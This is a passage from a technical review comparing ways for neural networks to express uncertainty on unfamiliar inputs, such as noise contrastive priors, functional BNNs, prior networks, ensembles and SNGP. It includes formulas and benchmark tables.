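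Regression with a few variables is easier in this respect. Independent noise changes every variable, including ones that hardly varied in the training data, so the loss discourages the network from ignoring them. The noise also breaks up correlations. If current and magnetic field always rose together in training, perturbed copies will include high current with a low field, even though each value looks normal by itself. Both advantages of an NCP depend on noise large enough to matter and few enough variables for the perturbed inputs to cover the unfamiliar combinations.

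### Test sets made of noise

Noise is also a convenient source of OOD test inputs, but testing only on noise can hide all of these failures. In the CIFAR-10 results, the same noise-trained network scored 1.000 on noise and 0.850 on CIFAR-100.

Tuning on noise can have a similar effect. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width of their weight prior partly by how uncertain the network was on uniform noise, and they used scaled-up uniform noise to test distant inputs. They also reported results on real images.

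In *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation*, Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026) compared a new method based on the activity of hidden units with ensembles and dropout on ten standard regression data sets. Instead of using real OOD data, they created OOD inputs by adding noise centred four standard deviations above zero to every variable. They then measured how strongly each method's uncertainty correlated with the label "OOD". The new method did best on six of the data sets.

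This test is very easy in principle. Every variable shifts upwards, so a single linear feature, the average of the rescaled variables, separates OOD inputs from familiar ones almost perfectly. With eight independent variables, that average has a standard deviation of about 0.35 around 0 for familiar inputs and is near 4 for OOD ones. The test includes no inputs that fall in gaps in the data, combine ordinary values in unusual ways or lie just outside the data. Franke and colleagues also tuned the new method, but not the others, on OOD inputs made in the same way.

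The tests did not include an NCP, but it would have an advantage when the test inputs are data with added noise, because it trains on inputs made that way. A high score would confirm only that the training worked on the kind of input it used. The gap splits are a harder test because they hold out a range of real inputs, so the network has to be uncertain about inputs that the noise was not designed to imitate.

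## How does it compare with other ways to get uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs?

Training inputs alone do not determine how uncertain a network should be elsewhere, so every method has to add an assumption. With an NCP, the assumption is that uncertainty should be high at noisy copies of the training inputs. Several other methods also train at extra inputs, but they choose those inputs differently or match a more detailed prior at them. The remaining methods use only the training data and measure either disagreement between networks or distance from the data.

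### Matching a Gaussian process at sampled inputs

The NCP term compares the model with its output prior at one input at a time, so it cannot control how outputs at different inputs vary together. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained a BNN to match a prior over whole functions, usually a Gaussian process, at several inputs jointly. Their training maximises

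(1/|B|) Σ_B E_q[ ln p(y | f(x)) ] − λ · KL( q(f_B, f_M) ‖ p(f_B, f_M) ).

B is a batch of training pairs, M is a set of extra inputs, and f_B and f_M are the function's values at the inputs in B and M, respectively. The weight λ is 1/|B|.

Suppose the prior gives two nearby inputs a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.9, while the network gives them the right variances but no correlation. If the KL divergence is computed separately for each input, it is 0 at both. The joint KL divergence is 3.43, so minimizing it pushes the network towards functions that change smoothly between the two inputs.

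In most of their experiments, Sun and colleagues drew the extra inputs uniformly from a box twice as wide as the data in every variable, extending half the data's range beyond each end. With eight variables, the data's range fills only 1/256 of this box. Most of the extra inputs therefore lie well outside the data, whereas an NCP with small noise keeps nearly all of its extra inputs close to the data.

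Sun and colleagues used inputs further from the training data because the network generalised poorly when they first tried searching for the inputs where the KL divergence was largest. They think such inputs probably lie close to the training data, where the data constrain the function most, so nothing makes the network follow the prior further away. This counts somewhat against the boundary hypothesis. However, they wanted the network to continue patterns such as waves, which is harder than keeping the error bars wide.

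Sun and colleagues tested their method on 20 noisy points from a sine wave, with a gap in the middle. With a periodic Gaussian process as the prior, their network continued the wave much as the exact Gaussian process did, with slightly narrower error bars. BBB could not fit the points until the researchers multiplied its weight penalty by 0.001, and even then it did not continue the wave. They call the NCP prior "not rich enough to encourage extrapolation and pattern discovery", but their main experiments do not include an NCP to test this.

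The functional BNN had a lower RMSE and NLPD than BBB on four of five small regression data sets with random test sets. On Yacht, NLPD fell from 2.41 to 1.03, and on Wine, the exception, it rose from 0.98 to 1.04. On five larger data sets, NLPD improved on two, stayed the same on one and worsened on two. Random test sets contain few unfamiliar inputs, so these results mostly measure accuracy and error bars on inputs similar to the training data.

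Contextual bandits are a better test of epistemic uncertainty. In these tasks, a learner sees some information, picks an action and receives a reward. The learner has to try actions whose rewards are uncertain to find the good ones. The table gives the average reward lost over several of these tasks, as a percentage of the reward lost by choosing at random.

| Method | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Functional BNN, six network sizes | 40.9–45.0 |
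| Gaussian process used as its prior | 41.7 |
| Dropout | 41.7 |
| BBB, 50 hidden units | 52.7 |
| BBB, 500 hidden units | 66.2 |

The functional BNN outperformed BBB by a wide margin, but not dropout or the Gaussian process, although Sun and colleagues describe it as outperforming other methods by a wide margin. The result supports their argument about network size, because BBB became much worse with more units and the functional BNN did not.

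A functional BNN takes more work than an NCP to prepare and train. The user first fits a Gaussian process to the data, and training then has to estimate the gradient of the KL divergence from sampled functions, because no formula exists. Burt and colleagues' overfitting results also apply to this objective. A better prior also doesn't remove the limits of a small network. On a simple cubic curve, a functional BNN with one hidden layer of 100 units could not produce varied enough functions.

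### Searching for low-density inputs

Instead of adding noise and accepting that many perturbed inputs land inside the data, one can estimate where the data are sparse and move the extra inputs there. Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, do this before training the error bars. They fit a mixture of normal distributions to the training inputs and create as many "pseudo-inputs" as there are training inputs. Each starts at a point drawn from the estimated density and takes up to five steps,

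x̂ ← x̂ − 0.4 ∇ℓ(x̂),

where ℓ measures how likely x̂ is under that density.

The steps move out of the data, and in a gap between clusters they move towards the sparse middle, which small noise rarely reaches when the gap is wide. This advantage depends on a density estimate that shows the gap, and Segonne and colleagues name this dependence as the method's main limitation.

Their network predicts a mean μ(x) and a distribution over the precision κ, which is one divided by the variance. The distribution is a gamma distribution with two outputs, α(x) and β(x), and gives a total predictive variance of β/(α − 1). The loss is

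Σ_train [ −E_q ln p(y | x, κ) + KL( q(κ | x) ‖ p(κ) ) ] + Σ_pseudo KL( q(κ | x̂) ‖ p(κ) ).

The last sum corresponds to the NCP term, but it does not contain the predicted mean. Segonne and colleagues train the mean first and then apply the last sum, so the pseudo-inputs cannot make the prediction less accurate. An NCP affects the mean directly, by penalizing its distance from μ_y, and also through the hidden layers.

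Their test of placement supports staying close to the data. They measured how much the network's precision differed from the prior at out-of-distribution inputs, where a smaller difference is better.

| Pseudo-inputs in training | Power plant data | White wine data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.655 | 1.719 |
| From the density search | 0.019 | 0.072 |
| Noise with standard deviation 15 | 0.023 | 0.941 |

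The distant noise moves an input in the 11-variable wine data by about 50 standard deviations, so this result doesn't test the noise that an NCP uses. It suggests that training on distant inputs does not necessarily fix the region near the data.

Segonne and colleagues originally planned to use noise like that of an NCP, but gave it up because it produced inputs inside the data and regularised the network too much. They compared noise with two versions of their own method on 12 data sets. The full search had the best variational bound on five, the starting points without any search steps on three, and noise on four. They measured the bound on ordinary test sets, so it gives little information about the error bars in unfamiliar regions.

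The width of their prior matters too. On the benchmark data, they set its variance to the squared error from a first training run. A network that matches this prior in a gap has error bars about as wide as its average error, although its errors in the gap may be much larger. On Kin8nm, a robot-arm data set, the prior's standard deviation is about 0.26, whereas an NCP with the usual setting trains towards 1. The narrow prior may explain why adding pseudo-inputs did not help more. When the training data had a gap, NLPD improved on seven of 12 data sets and worsened on four, while on random splits it improved on three and worsened on eight.

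For images, Segonne and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs it. They place the pseudo-inputs among the compressed codes instead of searching among pixels, which avoids grainy images. Sampled reconstructions became more accurate on all three image collections, but the likelihood improved only on pictures of clothing and worsened on house numbers and CIFAR-10. The method gives uncertainty about an image's reconstruction, so it would not replace an NCP in a network that predicts a number from an image.

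### Supplying real inputs

Prior networks apply the same idea to classification, usually with collected data in place of noise. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, introduced them a year before their work on the order of the KL divergence. For each input, the network outputs the parameters α₁, …, α_K of a Dirichlet distribution over the K class probabilities. Training minimises

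E_in[ KL( sharp Dirichlet ‖ model ) ] + E_out[ KL( flat Dirichlet ‖ model ) ],

where the flat Dirichlet has every α equal to 1.

The Dirichlet distribution separates noise from unfamiliarity, as the uncertain last layer does in regression. With three classes, α = (1, 1, 1) and α = (100, 100, 100) both predict a probability of 1/3 for each class, but the standard deviation of each probability is 0.24 in the first case and 0.03 in the second. The first α represents uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, and the second represents high confidence that the classes are equally likely.

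Malinin and Gales tested this separation on handwritten digits by adding strong noise to the images during both training and testing. An ordinary network's entropy then had an AUROC of only 0.584 for detecting characters from other alphabets, because the noisy digits were uncertain too. The spread of the prior network's Dirichlet distribution still reached 0.998. On clean CIFAR-10 photographs, the prior network also did better than an ordinary network and dropout, with the best uncertainty score for each:

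| OOD test images | Ordinary network | Dropout | Prior network |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.908 | 0.906 | 0.985 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.946 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.887 | 0.892 | 0.946 |

The prior network's error rate on familiar images was 8.5%, compared with 8.0% for the other two. The network needs only one forward pass, but like outlier exposure, it depends on how well the OOD training images represent those it receives later.

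Training towards a wide distribution at artificial inputs predates NCPs. In a 2017 paper on grading spoken English, Malinin, Gales and two colleagues trained a regression network to give a sharp output distribution on familiar inputs and a flat one on OOD inputs. Malinin and Gales later criticised this approach for mixing uncertainty due to unfamiliar inputs with uncertainty due to noise in the data. The Bayesian version of an NCP addresses this criticism by applying its penalty only to the epistemic variance.

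*Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* brings supplied inputs into BNNs. The user provides a set C of context points, which need no labels, and the penalty compares the network's outputs with the prior's at those points:

KL( q(f_C) ‖ p(f_C) ).

Context points are most useful when the user knows what kinds of inputs the network will have to handle. An NCP could use the same inputs, but it would compare outputs at each one separately. Neither method protects against a poor choice of points, such as Lee and colleagues' use of house numbers as their only OOD training images.

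### The objection to OOD training data

Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, object to methods that need OOD data at training time. They call this requirement "an unrealistic assumption" in many applications, because anomalies are diverse, rare or unknown in advance. The survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021) divides prior networks by whether they need OOD data.

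An NCP avoids the practical part of the objection because it generates its own OOD inputs by adding noise to the training inputs, so a team with 40 measurements and no other data can use one. It also has drawbacks. The user must choose the noise size without OOD data to check it against, each training step takes about twice the computation, and some of the noisy inputs land among the training data, where they interfere with the fit.

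The rest of the objection still applies. If anomalies are too diverse to collect, independent noise is unlikely to resemble them, especially with many input variables.

### A limited supply of confidence

Charpentier and colleagues' own method gets low confidence outside the data from the fact that a probability density must integrate to 1. An encoder turns the input x into a short list of features z. A normalising flow, which is an invertible network with a computable density, then estimates how common those features are in training. The density p(z) determines the evidence for the prediction,

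n(x) = N_H · p(z),

where N_H is a constant that fixes the total evidence available. Raising the evidence at training inputs leaves less for the rest of the feature space. The variance output of an ordinary network has no such constraint, so it can be small everywhere at once.

The evidence decides how much the network's prediction m(x) counts against a default m₀ that the user chooses in advance:

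mean = [ n₀m₀ + n(x)m(x) ] / [ n₀ + n(x) ].

Suppose the default is 0 with evidence n₀ = 1, and the network predicts 2. If the evidence for the input is 99, the final mean is 1.98. If it is 0.01, the final mean is about 0.02 and the error bars return to their default width. An NCP with μ_y = 0 trains the network towards similar behaviour at perturbed inputs, whereas this formula produces it wherever the feature density is low.

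Charpentier and colleagues prove that the evidence approaches zero far from the data in almost every direction, for an encoder with ReLU units and under mild conditions on the encoder and the density. NCPs have no comparable guarantee that the error bars will settle at the width of the output prior. But the theorem covers only the limit of very distant inputs, not gaps between clusters or inputs just outside the data. Feature collapse is also a serious risk, because an unfamiliar input with familiar features gets high evidence. The NCP term, by contrast, favors hidden layers that distinguish training inputs from noisy ones.

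### Disagreement between separate networks

A deep ensemble needs neither extra inputs nor a density estimate. One trains K ordinary networks from different random starting weights, each with a mean μₖ and a variance σₖ². Their combined prediction has

mean μ̄ = (1/K) Σₖ μₖ,

variance = (1/K) Σₖ σₖ² + (1/K) Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)².

An ensemble's variance has two parts. The first estimates noise, and the second, the epistemic variance, measures how much the networks' predictions differ. If five networks predict 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 at some input, their epistemic variance is 0.5. If all five level off at 1, it is 0, even if the nearest training input is far away. This can happen because the networks share their data and usually their architecture, and nothing in the training forces their predictions to differ.

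Ensembles nevertheless do well in practice. In Hofman and colleagues' ImageNet test, an ensemble was better than a single network or a BNN at detecting images clearly different from the training data. But an ensemble of K networks takes K times as much computation to train and run as one network, which matters when a surrogate has to be fast. Segonne and colleagues describe a variant that trains the members to disagree at extra inputs drawn evenly from the input space, which brings back the problem of choosing those inputs.

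Randomised prior functions, which Ian Osband and colleagues proposed in 2018, create disagreement in another way. Each member of the ensemble is a sum,

fₖ(x) = gₖ(x) + β·pₖ(x),

where pₖ is a network with fixed random weights and gₖ is the part that learns. Suppose two fixed networks output 0.6 and −0.4 at a training input whose label is 1, and β is 1. The learned parts then have to output 0.4 and 1.4 there, so that both sums equal 1. At an unfamiliar input, the learned parts have had no reason to cancel the fixed ones. If the fixed outputs are 2 and −1 there and both learned parts output 0.9, the predictions are 2.9 and −0.1.

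Like σ_y in an NCP, the scale β sets how uncertain the model is without data. Randomised priors also specify how outputs vary together, because each pₖ is a whole function. But those patterns come from the architecture and random weights of pₖ, not directly from the user, so the difficulty of predicting a function from its weights partly returns.

### Measuring distance from the data

SNGP, which Jeremiah Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, tries to get the behaviour of a Gaussian process from a single deep network. Its hidden layers are residual layers, which add a learned change to their input. Spectral normalisation limits the size of the weight matrices so that each change grows at most c times as fast as the input, with c below 1. After L such layers, the features h satisfy

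(1 − c)^L · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c)^L · ‖x − x′‖.

The network therefore cannot map different inputs to the same features. Its last layer approximates a Gaussian process with random cosine features, so its variance rises with distance from the training data in feature space.

The guarantee is weak in a deep network. With c = 0.5 and ten layers, the features of two inputs can be anywhere from 0.001 to 58 times as far apart as the inputs. Distance between inputs may also be the wrong measure. Light noise can change a photograph's pixel values by a large total distance without changing what it shows, so preserving pixel distance does not guarantee sensible uncertainty about the objects in it.

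A variance network by Nicki Skafte and colleagues, from 2019, uses distance more directly. It blends a learned variance s²(x) with a fixed value η:

σ²(x) = [1 − w(x)] · s²(x) + w(x) · η.

The weight w(x) rises from near 0 to 1 as x moves away from a set of reference points placed among the training inputs. With a suitable weight function, the predicted uncertainty reaches a chosen width both in gaps between the training inputs and far away from them, without any training in those regions. But the output is a total variance, so an active learner could not tell whether an input is unfamiliar or its data are noisy. Segonne and colleagues also consider such designs difficult to tune.

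### A direct comparison

Segonne and colleagues compared an NCP with BBB, deep ensembles, dropout, Skafte and colleagues' network and several other variance networks. They used 12 regression data sets, first with random test sets and then with the gap splits that Foong and colleagues introduced. Across the 24 combinations of data set and split type, BBB had the best likelihood on 11, while the NCP and the pseudo-input method each had the best on two. Both of the NCP's wins were on gap splits. The NCP never had the lowest RMSE, and Segonne and colleagues conclude that it significantly degrades the mean prediction.

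The detailed results do not support such a firm conclusion. On the red wine data, with outputs scaled to a standard deviation of 1, BBB has an RMSE of 0.01 and the NCP model has 0.10, while every other method has at least 0.76. Sun and colleagues' BBB had an RMSE of 0.64 rating points on Wine, which is about 0.8 on the same scale. The outputs are ratings by human tasters, so an error of 1% of their standard deviation is not believable. BBB and the NCP model have similarly tiny errors on white wine, Concrete and the power plant data. A fault in how these two models were run or scored seems more likely than near-perfect prediction.

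Results for the NCP and BBB are also missing on Carbon, Energy and Naval, the three data sets with more than one output, which leaves five. This is unfortunate because Energy and Naval are where Foong and colleagues saw factorised BNNs fail in gaps. The table gives average NLPD, which is the published log-likelihood with its sign reversed.

| Data set | NCP, random | BBB, random | NCP, gap | BBB, gap | Ensemble, gap | Skafte's network, gap | Pseudo-inputs, gap |
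|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 1.39 | 248.43 | 3.83 | 428.29 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 1.09 |
| Kin8nm | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Protein | 1.02 | 0.96 | 1.16 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.51 | 1.44 |
| Superconductivity | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 2.87 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.28 |
| Yacht | −0.63 | −1.57 | −0.41 | 11.62 | 0.58 | −0.43 | −0.71 |

On random splits, the NCP did worse than BBB on every data set except Boston, where BBB failed completely. On gap splits, it did better than BBB on every data set except Kin8nm. This is what one would expect from an NCP, which makes somewhat less sharp predictions within the training data in exchange for protection against overconfidence outside it. The evidence is weak, though, because the difference on Protein is within the variation between runs, and BBB's averages on Superconductivity and Yacht have standard deviations of 5.5 and 25, so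 a few bad splits probably dominate them.

The NCP seems to reduce accuracy only modestly on these data. Its RMSE was higher than BBB's in seven of the ten cases, but the gap exceeded 0.04 only on Kin8nm, where the NCP's RMSE was 0.40 and BBB's was 0.29 on random splits. The ensemble had a lower RMSE than the NCP in all ten cases.

The ensemble's NLPD is less informative because its error bars seem unreliable. On the Yacht gap splits, its RMSE was 0.07, yet its NLPD of 0.58 implies a typical predicted standard deviation of about 0.7. The same calculation gives about 0.7 on Kin8nm. Such similar error bars on unrelated data sets suggest that the variance was poorly trained, so the NCP, which beat the ensemble on three gap splits, might not beat a better-trained one. The NCP may also have been at a disadvantage, because Segonne and colleagues describe a single hidden layer of 50 units for the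 regression tests, while the NCP networks of Hafner and colleagues had at least two layers.

The benchmark does not include functional BNNs, context points, randomised priors, SNGP or the Natural Posterior Network. Without shared tests, readers have to choose between these methods and an NCP mainly by what each one requires and where its mechanism can fail.

| Method | Extra inputs in training | What becomes uncertain | Passes at prediction | Known weakness |
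|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP in a BNN | Noisy copies of the training inputs | The mean output | One | Noise may miss gaps and realistic OOD inputs |
| Functional variational BNN | Points sampled from a box around the data | Outputs at several inputs jointly | Several | Needs a fitted prior; can overfit |
| Density-searched pseudo-inputs | Points moved to sparse regions | The variance output | One | Needs a good density estimate |
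| Prior network | Usually collected OOD data | The class probabilities | One | Depends on the OOD collection |
| Context points | Unlabelled inputs from the user | Outputs at several inputs jointly | Several | The user must know which inputs matter |
| Natural Posterior Network | None | The prediction, through its evidence | One | Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features |
| Deep ensemble | None | The mean, through disagreement | One per network | Members can extrapolate alike |
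| Randomised prior functions | None | The mean, through disagreement | One per network | Scale and architecture determine the prior |
| SNGP | None | The last layer's output | One | Weak distance guarantee in deep networks |
| Skafte's variance network | None | The total variance | One | Hard to tune; mixes noise with unfamiliarity |
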